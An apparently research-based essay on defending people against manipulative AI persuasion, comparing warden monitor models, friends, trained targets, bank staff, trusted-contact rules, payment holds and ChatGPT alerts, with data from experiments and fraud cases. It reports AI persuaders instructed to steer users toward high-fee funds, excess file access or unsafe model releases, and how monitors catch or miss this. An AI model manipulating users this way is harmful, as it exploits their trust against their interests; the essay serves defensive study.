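| Decision | What the persuader wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of three funds | A fund that paid the broker a high fee and was not the best for the participant | 45 |
| Setting up a simple website | Access to everything in the user's home folder | 39 |
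| Pitching a plan to a board | A bold plan that the data suggested might pay less than a safe one | 38 |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) |

Some participants would have made these choices without persuasion, so 65.4% overstates how many people the AI persuaded. The comparison still holds, because such people should be about as common with a warden as without one. The figures for single decisions are less certain because each comes from only part of a small sample.

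The warden seems to have done best when it could base its warning on something concrete. In the investment task, participants could calculate each fund's expected return, and the warden advised one of them to stick to those calculations. In another warning, it explained that a website project did not need the user's whole home folder. Choosing between two job candidates involves weighing strengths and weaknesses, which makes steering harder to tell apart from ordinary discussion.

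A warden reading the woman's chat about the fund would have less information to judge from, because the chat doesn't include the fee or the fund's true record.

### What the false alarms cost

When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. The harm was greatest in the hiring and investment tasks. In the hiring task, the warden too often treated a fair discussion of the candidates as an attempt to steer the participant. In the investment task, it cast suspicion on honest advice to choose the fund with the best expected return, which reinforced some participants' existing worries about the worst case.

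The results of the other two tasks were less worrying. Participants with a warden were less willing to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder it needed, but they usually offered it a specific file or pasted in the text instead. In the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the better plan even when the AI was honest.

As with the second opinions on film reviews, the balance of benefit and harm depends on how common bad advice is. Suppose that one conversation in ten is manipulative. In 1,000 conversations, a warden with these rates would prevent 35 bad decisions among the 100 manipulative ones and spoil about 77 good decisions among the other 900. If m is the share of conversations that are manipulative, the benefits and harms balance when

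35.0 × m = 8.6 × (1 − m)

which gives m ≈ 0.20. Below one manipulative conversation in five, the warden would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

However, those mistakes may not be equally serious, since missing a decent fund costs much less than losing one's savings. If a bad decision costs ten times as much as a missed good one, the warden is worth having when more than about one conversation in 40 is manipulative. This favours using wardens for large payments and requests for passwords, but not for help with a recipe.

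A suspicious friend causes the same kind of harm, but less often, because people consult a friend about only some of their decisions.

### Simulations with much weaker wardens

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models from seven families played every part. The 14 scenarios included a sales representative selling a charity a subscription it did not need and a researcher pressing for the release of an AI model with unresolved safety problems. In one set of simulations, the persuader was the most capable model in its family and the target was the least capable. The warden's capability ranged from the target's level to the persuader's.

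| Warden | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the target | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the persuader | 10.8% |

The weakest wardens were only as capable as the targets, yet they provided almost 90% of the protection that the strongest did. One explanation is that a warden only has to look for signs of manipulation, while a target also has to carry on the conversation and reach a decision. The simulations partly support this. Targets with no warden resisted fairly well when instructed to look out for urgency, guilt and flattery, although several of the wardens protected targets better than these instructions did.

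The content of the warnings mattered too. Persuaders succeeded 23 points less often when wardens could explain what was wrong than when they could send only a fixed alert. A friend who says "I don't like the sound of this" is giving something close to the fixed alert, while one who says "They want you to pay before you can see the contract" is giving a reason the target can check.

These results are better evidence about recognising manipulation than about heeding a warning. Simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, except in the investment task. The warden also steered them away from good decisions more often than it did real people, with honest AI systems succeeding 14.8 percentage points less often when a warden was present. At those rates, about 40% of conversations would have to be manipulative before the warden prevented more mistakes than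 it caused.

Wardens also had trouble judging how serious a problem was. In the simulations, they sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative systems as about honest ones, but they sent medium-risk warnings more often about the honest ones. A medium-risk warning was therefore a poor sign of manipulation. Mild doubts from a friend who has some doubt about almost everything may be a poor sign too.

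The persuaders in these experiments could not see the warnings or respond to them, whereas a chatbot can argue back when its target tells it about a friend's objection.

### How a friend compares with a warden

The experiment with people makes it possible to put a measured value into the formula from the first section, q(1 − c × r × h). The warden was always present, so c, the probability that the target consults it in time, was 1. The persuader's success when the target was alone, q, was 0.654. The combined probability that the warden recognised the manipulation and the participant heeded it was therefore

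r × h = 1 − 0.304 / 0.654 ≈ 0.535

This is well above the 0.3 in the first section's invented example. The experiment can't separate the two steps, but r can't be more than 1, so h must have been at least 0.535. Under the formula's assumptions, people who would otherwise have given in heeded the warnings more than half the time, even though the warnings came from an unfamiliar program. They rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5.

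Now suppose that a friend is exactly as good as the warden at recognising manipulation and getting the target to listen, but that targets consult the friend in only 30% of cases, an invented figure. The persuader succeeds with probability

0.654 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.535) ≈ 0.55

The friend lowers the persuader's success rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for the warden. Even a friend who always recognised manipulation and always persuaded the target to stop would lower it only to about 46%.

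A real friend would also usually hear only the target's summary, whereas the warden read every message. If the woman forwards the whole chat, her sister can read what the warden would have read, but that includes half an hour of skilful persuasion, and the sister may end up liking the fund.

The warden also had an advantage in timing, because it could warn people repeatedly while they were still deciding and nobody in the experiment had spent weeks growing fond of the AI.

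On the other hand, a friend may know that the woman will need the money next year, or that she has never bought a fund before and doesn't understand this one. It is uncertain how much such knowledge helps. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some of their persuaders a profile of the participant's personality and experience with investing, programming and chatbots. Persuaders with a profile had a success rate about 20 points higher in the board pitch but 19 points lower in hiring, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and a questionnaire reveals much less about someone than her sister learns over 40 years.

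A friend may also be easier to trust than software, which would raise h, although the son's warning in the Singapore case still failed. Researchers could measure this advantage by having friends deliver warnings to one group and a program deliver the same warnings to another. They could also give a warden only the participant's summary, to see how much of its success came from reading the whole conversation.

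### Training the target or the friend

People might recognise manipulation more often if they knew how AI systems produce it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and choose which of two responses would earn a higher score. Along the way they learn how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

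The 274 participants, all living in the United States, then dealt with one of three persuaders. The first asked for donations to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from participants for no particular cause, and the third was a hotel-booking assistant that favoured certain "featured" hotels.

| Persuader | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
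| Money for no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel assistant | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues found that the number of people persuaded fell from about 59 in 100 to 48 with the tutorial, or by roughly a fifth. After they adjusted for differences such as experience with AI, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds compare the number of people who gave in with the number who did not, so this does not mean that 42% fewer people gave in.

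The evidence for even this effect is weak. The adjusted result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the unadjusted difference was just short of significance. None of the three persuaders was clearly less successful when considered separately. Participants knew they would not really pay anything, and the researchers did not test them again later, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

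The tutorial also didn't clearly help people tell good requests from bad ones. It weakened the charity's appeal about as much as that of the persuader with no cause. Fan and colleagues find the amounts encouraging, since trained people who gave in to the persuader with no cause promised it $43 on average, compared with $61 in the control group, while trained donors promised the charity more than control donors did. But only 11 people in each group gave in to the persuader with no cause, too few to show much.

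If training does work, training the target is probably better than training the friend. Suppose the tutorial reduced the persuader's success by a fifth in the example above, where targets consult a friend 30% of the time. Training the target would lower the overall rate from 55% to about 45%, because the training would apply in every conversation. Training the friend would help only when the target consulted them. Even if it raised r × h from 0.535 to 0.7, the persuader would still succeed about 52% of the time.

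Fan and colleagues trained only the people whom the AI was trying to persuade. It is still an open question whether the same tutorial helps someone spot manipulation in a friend's conversation. Researchers could easily test this by showing the same chats to trained and untrained people.

### Beliefs that spread through friends

A companion who fails to recognise manipulation may also believe the persuader and encourage the target. The warden in the experiment could not encourage people, because it could only warn them or say nothing.

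The closest sociological studies of how people win over their friends are of religious movements. These studies show how beliefs spread between people who trust one another, though joining a religion is not a sign of manipulation. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark recalls following the first dozen American members of the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, with John Lofland. They concluded that doctrine played only a small part at first and that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

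*Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (Everton, 2013) describes how the church's first missionary in California gave public talks that produced no converts. Her first three converts were close friends, followed by their husbands. Stark and Lofland also met people who liked the church's teachings but never joined, and who had many ties to people who disapproved of the church. This is some of the better evidence that companions can keep a person from joining a group. But it comes from a very small movement, and people with many outside ties may have had other reasons not to join, such as being busy.

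In 1980, Stark and William Sims Bainbridge published figures on Mormon missionaries in Washington State. Everton reports that one in 1,000 door-to-door contacts led to a conversion. The rate was 7% or 8% when a Mormon had suggested the person to the missionaries, and close to 50% when the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

Part of this difference comes from who gets invited rather than from the friend's influence. People invite friends who already seem interested, and someone who agrees to spend an evening with missionaries is more open to their message than someone who happens to answer the door. If hosts invited only people who had a 30% chance of converting anyway, their friendship would have added about 20 percentage points, not 50. We can't tell from the data which figure is closer to the truth.

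Other research suggests the same but doesn't establish how large the effect is. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, reviewed ten case studies of very different groups. They rejected several parts of Lofland and Stark's account of conversion, but singled out emotional bonds and intensive contact with group members as important.

Ties inside a group can also keep people from leaving. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, quotes Stark and Bainbridge's findings on a group that expected the world to end soon. Among its members, 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with 25% of more distant relations, such as in-laws, and two thirds of people with no relatives in the group. Close relatives may have believed more strongly to begin with, but leaving could also mean giving up their family.

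A persuader can cut a target off from friends or win those friends over, but it is hard to do both. Of the movements that David Snow and his colleagues studied, all but the Hare Krishnas recruited more than half their members through friends and relatives. The Hare Krishnas required members to break their outside ties, so members had no outside friends left to bring in and the movement had to recruit strangers in public places. An AI system is less constrained, because it can discourage a user from talking to her sister and still talk to the sister directly.

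People also join ordinary organisations through friends. In the 1990s, about 85% of members of Presbyterian congregations said they had joined because they already knew someone there, according to Everton's 2013 article. So a friend's recommendation is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

### A fraud that spread by invitation

Swindlers deliberately exploit this kind of trust. In an affinity fraud, they target people who share a bond such as religion. *Trust Busting*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the example of Bernard Madoff, whose Ponzi scheme paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Many of his victims were Jewish people and organisations.

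*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire, 2015) found that American schemes tended to be more successful when the swindler and the victims shared a bond. Success meant lasting longer, taking in more money or leaving the swindler with a larger share. Schemes that paid other people to recruit victims also did better. The study compared existing schemes, so these results may instead reflect more skilful swindlers being more likely to use both methods.

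Rantala (2019), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, studied how WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme, spread from person to person. The scheme ran from 2003 to 2008 and claimed to profit first from sports betting and later from currency trading. It attracted over 10,000 people, about one in 500 Finns. New investors could join only if a member who knew them personally invited them.

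Rantala worked from police records, including interviews with more than 3,000 investors. Rantala's 2016 draft of the article reports that 15.5% of those interviewed said a relative had invited them and 8.2% named a co-worker. The true shares may be higher, because the police did not ask how investors knew the person who invited them. The typical investor put in €8,000, or about 23% of a year's income before tax.

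Many of the people who passed on the invitation probably believed in the scheme. Most had already made a profit, at least according to the scheme's website, before they invited anyone else. A cautious person who asked a friend whether WinCapita really paid could therefore hear an honest and encouraging answer. The friend's experience was real, but it was no evidence that the company traded currencies. Inviters also had a reason to be enthusiastic, because they received a €200 credit for each person they brought in and 20% of that person's supposed profits.

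Asking someone older, richer or better educated might not have helped much. Investors in the Finnish Ponzi scheme were more likely than other Finns to have a degree, and in 61% of pairs the inviter earned more than the person invited. Investors also put in more when the inviter was older, better educated and better paid than they were. A companion paper, *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017), compared people invited by the same member and found that the inviter's income mattered most when it was only slightly above the investor's own. Some people may have invested more to keep up with a friend.

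Public warnings did not stop the scheme. In September 2007, a television journalist suggested that WinCapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told the police that the coverage had strengthened their faith in WinCapita. When the authorities took no visible action, investors assumed officials had looked into the company and found nothing wrong. About 26% of the investors in Rantala's data joined in 2008, months after the broadcast, although the records don't show how many of them knew about it.

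The case shows that trusted people can spread a fraud very widely, but not how often they spread one rather than stop it. The police interviewed people who had joined, and nobody recorded those who turned an invitation down, so a wife who talked her husband out of joining would not appear in the data. Since every investor needed an invitation, the records also can't show whether a friend's word persuaded people more than an advertisement would have.

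In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, a second AI agent that came to agree with the persuader did not clearly make people easier to persuade, which is a reason not to exaggerate the danger. But unlike a friend in WinCapita, that agent was new to the participants and had made no money from the advice.

### When one persuader reaches every friend

Asking several people is a natural safeguard against a friend who happens to be mistaken. Its value depends on whether the friends make their mistakes independently. Take an invented example in which the woman asks three friends about the fund, and each has a 40% chance of missing the manipulation. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

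0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4%. Now suppose that in 30% of cases the same AI has already persuaded all three friends, so that none of them objects. In the other 70%, they judge independently as before. The chance that all three miss the manipulation is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064 ≈ 0.345

or about 34%, more than five times as high.

Part of this increase comes from each friend now missing the manipulation more often, 58% of the time. But three independent friends with that miss rate would all miss it in only about 20% of cases, so the rest of the increase comes from the friends being wrong in the same cases. Asking more people would hardly help. With ten friends, the chance that everyone misses the manipulation is about 0.01% if they are independent, but at least 30% if the AI has persuaded them all in 30% of cases.

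WinCapita's pattern of invitations shows how friends can come to share a mistake. Three quarters of the investors invited nobody, while one invited 120 people. The most active inviters tended to meet many people through their work or church, such as sales representatives and managers. If an investor checked with two colleagues, the same manager might have invited them both.

Nobody knows how often one AI system could reach a whole circle of friends, and the 30% in the example could be far too high. The chatbot on the woman's investment website has probably never spoken to her sister. A general assistant that the whole family uses, or a persuader that joins their group chat, is more likely to have given them all the same advice. Even then, it would have to persuade them all. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that slipped its argument into everyday conversations barely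 changed anyone's mind.

Friends can also share a mistake because they check a claim in the same place. If a woman's sister checks an investment fund by asking the same website chatbot the woman used, she adds nothing to what the woman already knows. Using a different chatbot built on the same underlying model is less of a problem. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the strongest wardens, which were the same models as the persuaders, protected the targets best. They had the same abilities but no instructions to sell anything.

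## Banks, brokers and chatbots that bring in a third person

Banks, brokers and chatbot companies may notice that a target is in trouble even if the target never asks for help. Money usually has to pass through a bank or a broker, and the company that runs a chatbot can monitor its conversations. Any of them can question the target or alert someone the target trusts.

KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* describes how staff at an investment firm and a bank helped save a 76-year-old woman in Rhode Island from a scam. A caller posing as a criminal investigator accused her of involvement in drug trafficking, phoned every morning and warned that his team was watching her. On his instructions, she asked the investment firm Fidelity to move about $250,000 into her checking account, supposedly to buy property. An adviser said the firm first needed to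 know more about the property. The caller then sent her to her bank for $70,000 in cash, borrowed against her house. The teller refused to pay out so much and quietly messaged the branch manager, who had known the woman for years. The manager took her into an office to talk, and the scam ended with a call to the police.

The woman was so embarrassed that she has not even told her family how close she came to losing the money. Staff at two firms were able to protect her because she had to go through them to pay.

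### Staff who question a payment

In the 2019 survey of people who had reported scams, 20% of those who engaged with the scammer said that an organisation had tried to stop the scam. Of these, 51% lost no money, which DeLiema and colleagues call promising. But 30 of every 53 people who engaged lost nothing, or 56.6%. So among people who reported no intervention, the share who lost nothing must have been about

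(0.566 − 0.20 × 0.51) / 0.80 = 0.58

or 58%. At first sight, people did slightly worse when an organisation stepped in.

This comparison may hide a real benefit, because tellers and cashiers usually step in when someone is about to pay. Suppose that 1,000 people engage with a scammer and 400 of them see through the scam before they try to pay. Staff question 200 of the remaining 600, and 100 of those change their minds. Half of the people questioned then keep their money, but so do 400 of the other 800. Because the two rates are equal, the questioning looks useless even though it prevented 100 losses. The survey report doesn't include how close people without an intervention came to paying, so the 51% figure can't show whether interventions work.

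A six-month pilot of BankSafe, an online course for bank employees, compared employees who took the course with others who did not. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, developed the course, and researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated it. The pilot involved more than 1,800 employees at 82 banks and credit unions. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*, employees who took the course stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, or $865 each, while the others stopped $54,384, or $70 each. The trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected cases of exploitation.

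One customer may account for more than half of the money saved. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists a customer who avoided losing $500,000 among the pilot's results. AARP's figures imply that about 1,040 employees took the course. If one of them handled this case, excluding it leaves about $385 saved per employee, which is between five and six times the other group's figure rather than twelve times. AARP bases its estimates of later savings on this pilot, so this case may have inflated those too.

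KFF Health News calls the untrained employees a control group, but neither AARP nor Virginia Tech's summary, the *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, says that employees were assigned to the two groups at random. If branches chose their keenest tellers for the course, part of the difference is a selection effect. The totals are also for suspected exploitation, so they may include honest payments that staff stopped by mistake.

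Trained staff still miss some scams. Everyone at the Rhode Island woman's branch had taken the course, but staff there later saw nothing wrong when another older customer withdrew $9,000 for a kitchen renovation, and the money went to a scammer.

Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam can ask the police to come immediately. Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* reports that 45,488 calls from the scheme's launch in 2016 to the end of 2022 prevented £258.2 million of fraud, or about £5,700 per call. These totals have no comparison group. Some customers might have had second thoughts without the police, and others may have gone home and paid the same scammer online. The calls also came from branch staff, while someone who has been talking to a chatbot will probably pay on a phone or computer.

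### Laws that let advisers make the call

The best evidence on bringing in a third person comes from American state laws. Privacy rules used to make it hard for a financial adviser to tell a client's daughter about a suspicious withdrawal. In 2016, state securities regulators published a model law for cases where advisers or brokers suspected that someone was exploiting an older client. It allowed but did not require them to delay the payment and to call a trusted contact, meaning a person named in advance whom the firm may alert.

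Thirty states had adopted such provisions by the end of 2020, at different times. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect. For example, if monthly reports of exploitation rose from 1.0 to 1.5 per county in states without the law and from 1.0 to 1.3 in states with it, the law would have prevented 0.2 reports per county each month. This assumes that reports would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. Carlin and colleagues found no sign that trends in the two groups had differed before the laws took effect.

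Monthly reports from financial firms fell by 0.19 per county, or about 14% of the average. The fall was about 9% after one year and 23% after two, which fits with firms needing time to train staff and collect contacts' names.

Reports can fall without any drop in exploitation. For example, an adviser who calls a client's son might learn that a suspicious payment was for a new roof, and would then have nothing to report. Carlin and colleagues therefore also compared police-recorded financial crimes against people aged 65 and over with those against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state. Crimes against the older group fell relative to the younger group by about 4% after one year and 7% after two.

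The fall was mainly in reports from banks, and most of those reports concern theft by relatives and caregivers. Reports from money-transfer firms and similar businesses, which mostly concern overseas scams, did not fall. These firms rarely employ the advisers and brokers whom the laws cover, so the lack of change makes it more likely that the laws caused the fall elsewhere. But the study therefore found no effect on the scams that most resemble persuasion by an AI system.

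The study also can't separate the effect of the phone call from that of the delay. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that staff handle nine cases in ten by reaching the trusted contact and halt a payment only as a last resort. Some of the effect may also have come from deterrence. A nephew may decide not to steal from his aunt if he learns that her adviser can call her sister.

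The laws had a larger effect in counties where people had fewer social ties, as measured by Facebook friendships and the number of religious congregations. This suggests an alert adviser can partly make up for missing companions. However, both measures describe whole counties, so they don't show whether the isolated people there benefited most.

### Trusted contacts at American brokers

U.S. brokers must follow two similar rules from FINRA, both in force since February 2018. Rule 4512 requires a firm to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, aged 18 or over, for every customer who is not an institution, though the customer can decline to name one. The firm must also explain in writing when it might call that person. The contact can't trade in the account or make decisions about it, as a FINRA executive explains in ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is,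 and Isn't* (2023).

Rule 2165 allows a firm to hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. It covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must start an internal review immediately. It must also notify the trusted contact within two business days, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can extend it to 25 business days, or to 55 under FINRA's current limit if it has reported the matter to a state agency or a court.

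Many investors have not named a trusted contact. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts. In 2024, 42% had a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021 and 36% in 2018. Among those without one, 81% did not recall a firm asking them to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to. If everyone who was willing did so, the share with a contact would rise to about 68%.

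The way firms ask customers for a trusted contact may matter. FINRA's *Senior Investors and Trusted Contact Persons* advises firms to ask "Who is your trusted contact?" rather than whether the customer would like to name one.

Among people who often trade through a website or an app, 39% have a contact, compared with 70% of those who often trade through a person. This is unfortunate, because people who take advice from a chatbot probably also trade online. Investors without a human adviser also have nobody at the firm who knows what their normal requests look like.

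No study appears to have measured whether naming a trusted contact by itself reduces losses, but a rough calculation suggests that the gain would be modest. In the first section's example, 600 of 1,000 targets consult nobody in time. If 42% of them have a trusted contact and the firm notices a problem in one case in five (an invented figure), it calls about 50 contacts. Even if the call convinces every contact that the offer is bad, only half of those 50 targets heed the warning, and about a third of the people who heed it would have resisted anyway. The calls therefore save about 16 people. The true number could be lower, because people who keep their finances to themselves may also be less willing to name a contact.

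These rules might not help the woman with the investment chatbot. Rule 2165 covers her only if she is 65 or over or has an impairment. Even then, her firm might see nothing suspicious in her buying a legal but expensive fund. The owner of the investment website earns the fee and so has no reason to call her sister.

In August 2026, FINRA asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a rule that would close the age gap by letting firms delay a payment or trade by up to 10 business days for customers of any age. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that this is twice as long as FINRA had suggested a few months earlier. The firm would need a reasonable belief that fraud was under way, so the rule would help more against a fake trading platform than against one-sided advice.

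### When the trusted person is the exploiter

Relatives are often the ones taking the money, which is a serious objection to bringing one in. The share of cases involving relatives varies widely depending on which cases researchers count. Carlin and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, of a random sample of 1,051 reports of exploitation. Hall, Lichtenberg and Gomez studied clients of a programme that helps older people recover from exploitation in *Trust and Betrayal Trauma in Older Adult Financial Exploitation* (2023).

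| Cases counted | Suspected or confirmed exploiter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the Bureau's sample | Relative | 36% |
| The same reports | Stranger | 51% |
| BankSafe pilot cases in which staff saved money | Relative | 70% |
| 95 clients in the study by Hall and colleagues | Someone the client trusted | 34% |

The BankSafe figure may be high because tellers can see a son who stands beside his mother and answers for her, but can't see a scammer on the phone. The Bureau's figures come from a random sample, so they are a better guide to the cases that financial firms report. The Bureau also found that victims lost an average of about $50,200 when they knew the exploiter, compared with $17,000 when they didn't.

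These figures give the share of exploiters who are relatives, so they don't mean that a third of trusted contacts are thieves. The share of relatives who exploit anyone must be far smaller, since nearly everyone has relatives and most people are not victims. Customers also choose the contact themselves and can avoid naming a relative who keeps asking for loans.

A dishonest contact can still do harm. If the firm calls him about a suspicious withdrawal, he learns that the firm has noticed it and can offer a false explanation. Under the model state law, an adviser who suspects the contact does not have to call him. A contact who has no control over the account is less dangerous than a relative with power of attorney, who can move the money directly.

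Persuasion adds a different risk, because the target of a romance-baiting scam may trust the scammer more than anyone else and could name them as the contact. The organisation of state regulators that drafted the model law has asked FINRA, in a letter on *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, for clearer rules on how firms use and verify the names customers give. Firms could reduce the risk by asking for a contact when the account opens, probably long before any scam begins. Among investors with a trusted contact, 65% told Lin and colleagues that they had named the person while opening an account.

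### What a hold costs the customer

A payment hold works even when the target ignores every warning, as the father in the Singapore case did. A bank could have protected him for a few weeks by holding his payments.

Minnesota lets financial institutions hold transactions for three weeks if they believe someone is exploiting an older customer. *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety* (DeLiema, 2025) reports that the state opened 638 investigations in 2024 after referrals for holds. Holds followed in about 120 of them (19%) and protected $8 million, or roughly $66,000 per hold. As with the British police calls, nobody knows how much of this money the customers would otherwise have lost, or how many of them sent it once the hold ended.

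DeLiema also interviewed 12 older people whose accounts had been on hold, or people speaking for them. They agreed that the hold had kept the money from the scammer, but they were angry with their banks and trusted them less. *Financial Protection Versus Self-Determination* (Gao, DeLiema and Bindra, 2026) describes the interviews in more detail. Most understood that the hold was meant to protect them, but some saw it as an attack on their independence. Many did not know why it was in place or how long it would last, and some had trouble paying their bills. Several still felt love or trust for the person who had taken their money, as well as anger, and such people may side with the scammer against the bank.

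Banks see similar reactions. The ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of an American bankers' association, surveyed 158 banks in 2024 for *State ‘Hold’ Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. Of the 42 that had used a state hold law, 43% said it had helped prevent exploitation and 33% said it was too early to tell. Negative reactions from customers were reported by 45%, and 17% said that customers had closed their accounts. A customer who leaves in anger takes the money to a bank that doesn't know about the scam. Only 47% of the banks said they had notified a trusted contact, so many holds probably give the customer time to think without involving anyone new who could help.

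The cost of a hold depends heavily on its length. At 5% annual interest, delaying an honest $10,000 payment for two weeks costs the customer about $19, while letting a scam through costs the full $10,000. If lost interest were the only harm, a bank could delay about 520 honest payments for every scam it stopped and still break even. A friend's mistaken warning can cost more than a delay, because it may put someone off a good investment altogether.

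But interest is often the smallest cost of a hold. A delayed payment can lose someone a house, and a hold on the whole account can leave bills unpaid. These costs grow quickly as a hold gets longer. In January 2026, FINRA proposed raising the maximum hold under Rule 2165 from 55 business days to 145, or about 29 weeks. The American Securities Association, an industry group, backed short delays but objected to freezes lasting months, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*.

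Adults are entitled to make bad investments, and until recently many financial institutions treated that as a reason not to interfere. The argument is weaker when someone has lied to the customer, because the woman who buys a fund without knowing about its fee has not chosen to pay it. A brief delay gives her time to find out and decide for herself. If she learns about the fee, talks to her sister and still wants the fund, delaying her further replaces her judgement with the bank's.

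Gao and colleagues suggest letting people use some of their money during a hold and explaining more clearly what is happening. A short hold on only the suspicious payment, with a call to someone the customer chose in advance, would address most of the complaints in their interviews. No experiment has tested that combination against a longer hold.

### An alert from ChatGPT

Banks can notice persuasion only when it leads to an unusual payment, while a chatbot provider can notice trouble earlier, in the conversation itself. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adult ChatGPT users a feature that can alert someone they trust.

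OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user nominate one adult as a trusted contact. The adult has a week to accept. Automated systems then check the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of self-harm. If they find any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to approach the contact first. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app.

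The message says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in. It includes no quotations or transcripts. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The feature extends an earlier one that alerts parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress.

OpenAI's announcement cites expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide, which is a good reason to try such alerts. But it gives no figures for adults or teenagers on how often the alerts are correct or whether they lead to help. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect what the user is going through.

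The feature might help someone like the 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT what she kept from her family. But she would first have had to give OpenAI the name of someone close to her. A person determined to keep a secret may never do that, or may switch to a chatbot that does not send alerts.

The feature covers only self-harm. It would not alert the contact if a user described sending her savings to an online boyfriend she had never met, or came to believe a conspiracy theory over weeks of conversation.

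Extending the alerts to manipulation would be difficult because a person in crisis may say so, but a target of manipulation usually doesn't know anything is wrong. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, and a detector caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones, then in a million conversations it would flag 900 manipulative ones and 9,990 honest ones. About 11 in 12 alarms would be false. These rates are invented, but the wardens in the experiments by Wachowiak and colleagues also raised false alarms about honest advice. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but they would have to read nearly 11,000 private conversations.

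A false alarm also does more harm when it goes to another person. Only the user sees a warden's mistaken warning, but a mistaken alert tells the woman's sister that someone may be deceiving the woman. The woman might then stop discussing money with the chatbot or remove her sister as a contact. The system could limit this harm by sending the first warning to the user alone and alerting the contact only before a large or irreversible payment. But a chatbot often can't detect whether the user is about to pay, and the bank that can detect the payment usually has no information about the conversation.

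Whether a provider alerts a third person also depends on its interests. OpenAI has little to gain from hiding a user's distress from a friend, but the owner of the investment website profits when its chatbot persuades her. An alert about that chatbot would have to come from elsewhere, such as her bank or a separate warden on her phone.

Even a correct alert would leave the woman's sister with a lot to do. If it followed OpenAI's model, it would prompt her to check in but leave out what the chatbot had said, so she would have to learn that from the woman.

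## How relatives and friends help people already under someone's influence

An alert or a phone call brings a companion into the conversation, but the target still has to act on what the companion says. That is hardest for someone who has already trusted the persuader for months or handed over most of their savings. The father in the Singapore case kept paying after his son showed him that the platform was fake. Much of what researchers know about winning people back comes from the new religious movements of the 1970s and 1980s, often called cults, whose members' parents tried methods ranging from letters to kidnapping.

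### How many people leave without help

To judge whether a family got someone out, we need to know how many people would have left anyway. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed the research, including her own study of the Unification Church in Britain, which had found that 90% of the people who attended one of the church's workshops did not join, and that most of those who did join left within two years. According to BRIN, a British collection of religious statistics, she surveyed 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 applicants in the London area.

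A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) reports that of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop, about 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Few joined even though church members never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, Galanti (1984), an anthropologist, describes attending a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and saw none, but she found the socialising subtle and powerful, and felt its influence on herself.

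Friends and relatives may have helped some guests at Unification Church workshops resist joining. In *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 people through the church's American workshops. About 9% joined, and they had weaker ties to people outside the church than the guests who dropped out did. This fits the idea that companions protect people, but only about nine people joined. People with weak ties may also have joined because they were unhappier or new in town.

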